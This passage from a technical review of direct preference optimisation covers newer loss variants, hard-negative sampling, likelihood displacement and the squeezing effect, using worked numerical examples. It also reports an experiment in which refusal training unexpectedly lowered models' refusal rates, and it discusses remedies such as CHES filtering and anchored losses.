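Fan and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, with different values of γ. On small-gap data, the win rate rose from 3.2% at γ = 6 to 49.5% at γ = 1, while on large-gap data it stayed between 30% and 32%. They conclude that γ has to fit the gaps in the data, but they used β = 2 for the small-gap data and β = 10 for the large-gap data. With γ = 6, the chosen response's tokens must on average be about 20 times as probable as the rejected response's on the small-gap data, but only 1.8 times as probable on the large-gap data. The different values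 of β could explain much of the contrast in win rates.

Their own method, ξ-DPO, replaces β and γ with one setting. If $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

$$L = \left[\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(\xi - \frac{a_w-a_l}{|a_w+a_l|}\right)\right]^2$$

Averages of −0.8 and −1.2 give a ratio of 0.4/2, or 0.2. The loss pushes this ratio up towards the target ξ. LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers, so pairs whose ratio exceeds the target have little effect. The trainer computes the starting model's ratios on the dataset and sets ξ at their 90th to 95th percentile for small-gap data, or their 97th to 99.9th percentile for large-gap data.

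Fan and colleagues report better results than existing methods, and choosing a percentile is simpler than tuning two settings. But every pair in a dataset has the same target, so the loss trains the model to separate two equally good responses by as much as a good and a bad one. The loss also cannot detect a wrong label.

### Correcting a biased judge with human labels

Xia and colleagues combine many labels from a language model with a small set from people. Their method, debiased DPO, has the language model label the human-labelled pairs too, and uses the differences to correct the loss:

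$$L_{\text{debiased}} = L_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell_i(\text{AI label})-\ell_i(\text{human label})\big]$$

$L_{\text{AI}}$ is the ordinary DPO loss on the pairs with AI labels, $n$ is the number of human-labelled pairs, and $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss for one of them. The weight $w_i$ corrects for the two sets of responses coming from different models.

The bracket is zero when the two labels agree. When they disagree, it equals the implicit reward of the person's choice minus that of the judge's choice, since $\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)=m$. Subtracting it pushes the policy towards the human choice with constant strength. For the judge that picks the longer of two equally good answers 80% of the time, the AI labels push towards the longer answer with an average strength of 0.3. People split evenly, so the correction pushes towards the shorter answer with the same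 average strength and cancels the bias. As in the debiased contrastive loss, the trainer doesn't need to know which labels are wrong.

The weights could be a problem for long responses. Each weight is the product of two ratios, one per response, and each ratio compares the probabilities that two models give to the entire text. If the first model gives every token a probability 1% higher than the second does, the weight for two responses of 200 tokens is about 53. A few pairs could then dominate the correction. Xia and colleagues report results close to those from training on human labels alone in sentiment generation, summarization and dialogue. The correction removes the judge's bias but not the random noise in human labels, which is highest for close pairs.

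### Random choice among the top-ranked negatives

*Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies DPO to product recommendations. The chosen item is the user's actual next item, and the rejected one is some other product. But the user may never have seen the rejected product, and the products that the model ranks highly are the most likely to appeal to them. The paper's method, RoDPO, therefore picks the rejected product at random from the top 50 instead of always using the top-ranked one.

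If five of the 50 products would appeal to the user, including the top one, always rejecting the top product is wrong every time. Rejecting one of the 50 at random is wrong 10% of the time and selects any particular product only 2% of the time. ANCE benefits in the same way from picking at random among the top 200 passages.

On a dataset of toys and games, RoDPO's NDCG@5 was 0.0521, compared with 0.0495 for the best earlier system, but the two systems also differ in architecture. In a direct comparison of sampling rules, always taking the top product was only slightly better than picking any product at random, and picking from the top 50 was best.

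Hard negatives can do harm in metric learning (the training of embeddings to reflect similarity) as well as in DPO. InfoNCE also pushes negatives away, and it pushes the closest ones hardest. Unfiltered hard negatives lowered the score of *RocketQA*'s retriever by 7 points. Huang, Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast when they argue that hard negatives are riskier in DPO because it actively suppresses the rejected item, while in metric learning they define the boundary between matches and non-matches. A better reason for caution is that DPO's single rejected response receives the entire push instead of sharing it with other negatives.

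They also assume that rejected responses in language-model training are incorrect, and therefore that false negatives are mainly a problem for recommendation. That may hold for mathematics with reliable checking, but not for UltraFeedback, where many pairs are nearly tied. Random selection could help with UltraFeedback too, though language-model training rarely provides 50 candidates per prompt. With five candidates, MC-PO's random sampling worked about as well as always choosing the hardest one.

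### Would a limit on the rejected response's score help?

Some retrieval teams accept a negative only if it scores below 95% of the positive's score. A percentage threshold makes no sense for reward-model scores, because only differences between rewards matter. If two responses score 2.0 and 1.8, the second passes because its score is 90% of the first. Adding 10 to every score gives 12.0 and 11.8, and the second now fails at about 98%, although the difference is still 0.2.

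Requiring a minimum gap between the two rewards would avoid this. If the rewards are well calibrated, a minimum of 2 would keep the share of wrong labels at or below 12%. A trainer could also set the minimum in standard deviations, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. When the highest-scoring response was the chosen one, a rule against using any response above the mean as the rejected one would have avoided the two worst results for close pairs, 42.3% and 28.4%.

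Retrieval teams then take the highest-scoring negatives below the limit, because the model learns the most from them. In Xiao and colleagues' results, choosing rejected responses closer to the limit brought no benefit for preference pairs. The win rate was 48.2% with a rejected response at the mean, 48.3% at μ − σ and 49.1% at μ − 2σ.

These results come from general instructions, where quality is a matter of judgment. In mathematics and programming, a test can show that a response is wrong even when it is very close to the correct one. The program `max(0, max(xs))`, for example, would fail the test however highly a reward model scored it. A limit on the score could therefore remove some of the most useful near misses, so it makes most sense when there is no more reliable check than the score.

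## Why similar pairs can lower the probability of the chosen response

DPO can make the chosen response less likely even when the preference label is correct, because the margin between the chosen and rejected responses can grow while both lose probability. Suppose both start with a log-probability of −100. If training takes the chosen response to −110 and the rejected one to −130, the margin between them is 20 and the loss at β = 0.1 drops from 0.69 to 0.13.

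Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The lost probability has to go to other responses. Displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Recent papers still report this problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses towards zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a critical issue and links it to pairs whose responses the model treats as similar.

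### A worked example with one-token responses

A language model scores each possible next token $z$ by the dot product $W_z\cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden state for the text so far and $W_z$ is the token's output vector. This score is the token's logit, and a softmax over the logits gives the probabilities. If both responses consist of one token, the softmax denominators cancel and

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)=(W_w-W_l)\cdot h$$

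where $W_w$ and $W_l$ are the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. The quickest way to increase this difference by changing $h$ is to move $h$ along $W_w-W_l$, so a DPO step moves it in that direction. The step changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary, by $W_z\cdot(W_w-W_l)$ per unit of step length.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens with two-dimensional output vectors. The direction of the step is (1, 0) − (0.9, −0.6), or (0.1, 0.6).

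| Token | Output vector | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | (1, 0) | 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.06 |
| Rejected | (0.9, −0.6) | 0.2 | −0.27 | −0.43 |
| Third token | (−0.5, 1) | 0.3 | +0.55 | +0.39 |

The last column is the change in logit minus the average change, 0.161, in which each token counts in proportion to its probability. The chosen token's logit rises, but by less than this average, so its probability falls. (These rates hold for small steps. Over one whole unit, the chosen token drops from 0.50 to 0.45 and the third token climbs from 0.30 to 0.42.)

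This happens because the first two vectors are similar. Both point mostly to the right, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of their rightward component and leaves a direction almost straight up, towards the third token. If the rejected token's vector were (−1, 0) instead, the step would run along (2, 0) and the chosen token's log-probability would rise by 1.7 per unit.

A token's output vector encodes some of its meaning. The vectors for "No" and "Never" presumably share a large component related to negation, and the difference between them may have little to do with negation. Razin and colleagues measured such differences in three language models and found that the part perpendicular to the chosen token's vector was longer than the part parallel to it.

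The example keeps the output vectors fixed, whereas training normally changes them too. The exact formula then has an additional term,

$$\big(1-\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\,\|h\|^2$$

which is never negative and so pushes the chosen token up. In the example, the three probabilities imply a hidden state of about (1.22, 1.32), which makes this term 2.3 and easily outweighs the fall of 0.06. Razin and colleagues also prove that the chosen token can never lose probability if only the output vectors change. Displacement therefore requires the hidden state to move far enough to outweigh the output vectors. In a real model, many layers of weights act on the hidden state together, which may move it much farther than in this formula, where it is a single free vector.

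### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using the one-word prompts from the first section. They fine-tuned each model on suitable answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Gains for similar tokens | Gains for tokens with another meaning |
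|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" | – |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variant of "No" | "Yes" and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" | – |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" | – |
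| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the chosen and rejected tokens were opposites, the probability lost by the chosen token went to harmless variants that differed only in capitals or a leading space. This was true even in the case with the largest drop. When the two tokens were near-synonyms, some of the lost probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The similarity between the tokens evidently affected where the probability went more than how much of it moved.

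The falls look more dramatic than they are, because each is the largest drop between any two points in training rather than the drop from the start. In OLMo-1B's "Yes" over "No" runs, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.87 in the first five steps, so DPO training produced most of the 0.96 peak. When the probability later fell to 0.27, it was probably still higher than at the start, which wouldn't count as displacement under the definition above. The shift to the opposite meaning can also be temporary. In the same model's "No" over "Never" runs, "Yes" had gained 0.40 after five steps, but by step 25 the largest gain was 0.90, for "no" with a leading space.

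*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar curve, in which the chosen response's log-probability rises slowly and then declines while the rejected one's falls throughout. Its analysis finds that the change depends on the initial probabilities and the geometry of the model's outputs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) examines a single gradient step on one pair. The step raised the probability of the chosen response and of responses similar in meaning, but hardly changed that of an unrelated response. The paper suggests that this spillover may contribute to displacement, although the chosen response did not lose probability in that test.

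### CHES, a similarity score for longer responses

When responses have many tokens, their hidden states matter as well as the output vectors. Training on one token changes the output vectors in proportion to the hidden state at that position, which affects predictions at every other position whose hidden state points in a similar direction. Lowering the probability of the rejected response's tokens can therefore also lower the probability of the chosen response's tokens.

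The exact effect is a sum over all pairs of positions, each with a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that more than 69% of these coefficients were positive and simplified the sum by setting them all to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the chosen response's tokens, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. If $H_w$ is (3, 1), a rejected response with $H_l$ = (2.5, 1.5) has a score of −1, and a less similar one with $H_l$ = (0, 2) has a score of −8. A higher score predicts more displacement.

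To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen responses' log-probabilities fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. Two other measures of similarity, edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) and the dot product of the two responses' last hidden states, did not predict the falls.

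Length may explain part of this success. Hidden states of different responses nearly always have positive dot products, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms and raises the score. If the response at (2.5, 1.5) were twice as long and its sum were (5, 3), its score would be +8 instead of −1. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, and the extra length also adds more terms to the DPO gradient. Comparing the score with length alone would show how much the hidden states contribute. To filter data, Razin and colleagues use a version of the score that averages hidden states instead of summing them, which removes the length bias.

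The score is consistent with the damage done by near-copies, such as the rejected responses that Chen, Liu and colleagues made by swapping two tokens of the chosen one. $H_l$ is then almost equal to $H_w$, so the score is close to zero, whereas an unrelated response of the same length would usually score well below zero. The two responses are identical up to the first swapped token, so their gradients cancel exactly there. Most of the remaining gradient trains the model to avoid scrambled word order, which it probably avoided already. Edit distance may have failed on UltraFeedback because few pairs in that dataset are this close in wording.

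Other pairs in the dataset can further lower the probability of the chosen response. Razin and colleagues analyse this for one-token responses and find that hidden states of different prompts also tend to point in similar directions. Training on a second prompt therefore moves the first prompt's probabilities towards the second prompt's chosen token. This lowers the probability of the first prompt's chosen token if that token is the rejected one in the second pair. It can also do so when the two pairs have no token in common, if the second pair's chosen token is more likely after the first prompt than the second pair's rejected token.

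### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement is more serious when the responses that gain probability are harmful. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse requests from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or non-refusal. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model broke ties.

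Gemma and Llama already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The training had no other goal, such as making the models more helpful, that could have competed with refusing.

The pattern resembles training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". Two refusals differ in ways that have little to do with refusing, and the probability they lose can go to answers that comply. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. The rate did not fall after DPO on human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer, where various other models had written the responses.

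Razin and colleagues compared two ways to stop the chosen response's probability from falling. The first added a supervised term to the loss that directly raises this probability. The second kept the original loss but trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Both worked, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

The filter keeps only 5% of about 370 training pairs, or about 18, which fit into a single batch of 32. Keeping up to 15% worked equally well, but with more pairs the refusal rates fell again. Part of the protection may come from training less, which a run on 18 random pairs would test. Less training can't explain why refusal rates rose above their starting point, though. The low-scoring pairs also tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal. The judge's labels alone could have identified such pairs, so CHES would be more valuable for data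 without such clear categories. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering with CHES improves general instruction following.

### When the rejected response is already improbable

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute displacement to a different kind of rejected response, one the model would almost never write. They call the mechanism the squeezing effect.

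Suppose training only pushes one token down and acts directly on the logits. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $\pi_l$ that of the token pushed down, the log-probability of every other token changes at the rate

$$\pi_i+\pi_l-\sum_j \pi_j^2$$

The table applies this to four tokens. The columns on the right give the change in log-probability per unit step.

| Token | Probability | Training pushes down D | Training pushes down A |
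|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.33 | +0.36 |
| C | 0.09 | −0.44 | +0.25 |
| D | 0.01 | −1.52 | +0.17 |

Pushing down the most likely token, A, raises all the others. Pushing down the least likely token, D, raises only A, and most of that probability comes from B and C because D has almost none to lose. If C were the chosen token, an extremely easy negative like D would have made it less likely.

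When preference data comes from other models or from people, the model being trained often assigns both responses a low probability. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 examples, ran DPO for eight passes through the data, and tracked the probability of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. The chosen response, the rejected response, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences all became less likely.

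To find out which tokens had gained probability, Ren and Sutherland recorded the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. The model had become much more confident in its top predictions, whether or not they were good. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

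Their remedy is to raise the probability of the rejected responses before DPO lowers it. They fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and rejected responses, ran ordinary DPO, and compared its answers with those of a model fine-tuned only on the chosen ones. The table shows how often each judge preferred the answers of the model trained on both.

| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
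|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the model was slightly worse than the other model, as one would expect after training on rejected answers. After DPO, it was better, though the judges disagree about how much.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, likewise attributes squeezing to easy negatives. It argues that DPO's weight often doesn't shrink enough to suppress the gradient from the rejected response, even when the loss on the pair is small. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that machine unlearning, which removes information from a model, and reinforcement-learning methods such as GRPO also lower the probability of some responses, so squeezing could matter there too.

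Razin and colleagues object that the simple model behind this account leaves out the gradient that raises the chosen response's probability. If C is chosen and D rejected in the example above, the two gradients together raise C's log-probability by 0.92 and lower A's and B's by 0.08 each. In this simple model, the chosen token can't lose probability and the favourite doesn't gain any. Squeezing may still occur in longer responses, because once the two texts diverge, the language model predicts the rejected response's tokens in contexts where no chosen token provides an opposing gradient. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the combined effect is more complicated than their analysis of one token.

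Wang and colleagues also object that the effect of one update may not persist through a whole training run. When they trained models only to make responses less likely, the updates moved the models steadily towards the answers they gave at the end, as squeezing would lead us to expect. In their DPO experiment, covered earlier, the rejected half of the gradient had no steady effect of this kind. This result weakens the claim that squeezing determines what a model finally writes. It is weaker evidence about displacement, because Wang and colleagues measured support for the final answers and not the probability of the chosen responses.

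Improbable rejected responses can't be the only reason the chosen response becomes less probable, because the refusal experiment used responses that the models had just written. Taking rejected responses from the current policy avoids pushing down improbable text, but a policy that already behaves well will often write two similar good answers, and training on such a pair can lower the probability of the chosen one.

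### How displacement differs from embedding collapse

Likelihood displacement resembles the collapse of an embedding model to a single point, although the outcomes differ. In both cases, the scores come from dot products, and a negative that is very similar to the positive sends the update in a bad direction.

| | Collapse to a point | Likelihood displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a very similar negative | It moves towards the anchor along with the positive | The pull and the push largely cancel, and the remainder favours other tokens |
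| Outcome | All inputs have the same embedding | Responses outside the pair gain probability |
| Can the model still tell positive from negative? | No | Yes, and the margin keeps growing |
| Loss | The triplet loss stays at the margin | The DPO loss keeps falling |
| Do the scores have a fixed total? | No | Yes, the probabilities add up to one |

The chosen response loses probability because the probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose the three vectors in the first example were passage embeddings and $h$ were a query embedding. A retriever trained on dot products, with the rejected passage as its only negative, would move the query in the same direction. The positive's score would rise by 0.10. The third passage's score would rise by 0.55, but this wouldn't lower the positive's score. In a language model, the third token can gain probability only if other tokens lose it.

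The third passage could still come to rank above the positive, as unlisted passages do when a list of negatives is out of date. A trainer who samples new responses between rounds of DPO could notice that the model has started to answer "Yes" and mark that answer as rejected.

### When displacement is harmless

A lower probability for the chosen response often does not matter. Most instructions have many good answers, and the dataset contains only one of them. A large fall can also come from small changes in the probabilities of individual tokens. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% less likely, the whole response becomes almost 30,000 times less likely, although the model may just be phrasing the same content differently. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved instruction following in many models, which suggests that displacement is often harmless for that task.

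Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) argue in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* that lowering the probability of a few good responses mislabeled as rejected may do little harm, because a language model has many other good ways to answer. This argument depends on the probability moving to those other good answers. In the refusal experiment, many other refusals were available, yet the models began to comply.

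Only a few answers to a mathematics problem are correct, so Razin and colleagues expect almost any displacement of probability away from the chosen response to be harmful in mathematics. They cite earlier reports that DPO can lower scores on mathematics and reasoning tests. A trainer can monitor the chosen responses' log-probabilities without extra computation, since the DPO loss already uses them. But to find out which responses have become more likely, the trainer has to sample from the model and check what it writes.

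### Losses that anchor the chosen response

The most direct remedy is to reward the model for keeping the chosen response likely. Several variants of DPO, including RPO and CPO, add a supervised term:

$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Razin and colleagues show that, for a single pair, adding a log-likelihood term for the chosen response with weight λ adds $\lambda\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\|^2$ to the rate at which that response's log-probability changes. This contribution is never negative, so it always pushes the log-probability up, but whether it keeps the log-probability from falling overall depends on λ. Giving the chosen response a larger weight than the rejected one inside the loss has a similar effect. DPOP adds its correction only while the chosen response is less likely than it was at the start of training.

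The first example also shows that an anchor can slow the growth of the margin. With fixed output vectors, the supervised term moves the hidden state along (0.47, −0.18), while DPO moves it along (0.1, 0.6). The dot product of these directions is −0.06, which equals the change in the chosen token's log-probability. The chosen response loses probability exactly when the two gradients oppose each other, so the anchor slows the margin's growth whenever it is needed.

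In this case, a supervised term with 0.24 times the strength of the DPO step stops the chosen token's fall and only slightly reduces the growth of the margin, from 0.37 to about 0.36. But the third token's log-probability still rises by 0.24 per unit, with all of its added probability now coming from the rejected token. To stop that rise as well, the supervised term would need about 0.62 times the strength of the DPO step. A weaker term can therefore hold "No" steady while "Yes" continues to take probability from "Never". This may be one reason why filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did.

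The best strength also varies between models. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.01 to 1, and 0.1 worked best for Llama and 1 for Gemma. Newer methods use other constraints. *ACPO* (2026) treats the chosen and rejected responses asymmetrically in models that process images and text, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model.

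An anchor also makes the quality of the chosen responses more important. Morimura and colleagues argue that raising the probability of a poor chosen response does more harm than lowering that of a good rejected one, because the poor response takes probability from all the better answers. In their method, the current model writes a new response to each prompt before every pass through the data, and the trainer drops a pair if a reward model scores the new response above the chosen one. This filter improved a 160-million-parameter model trained on data of mixed quality. They designed it for ordinary DPO, but it is even more important with an anchored loss, since the supervised term keeps raising the probability of a poor chosen response after the DPO weight has become small.
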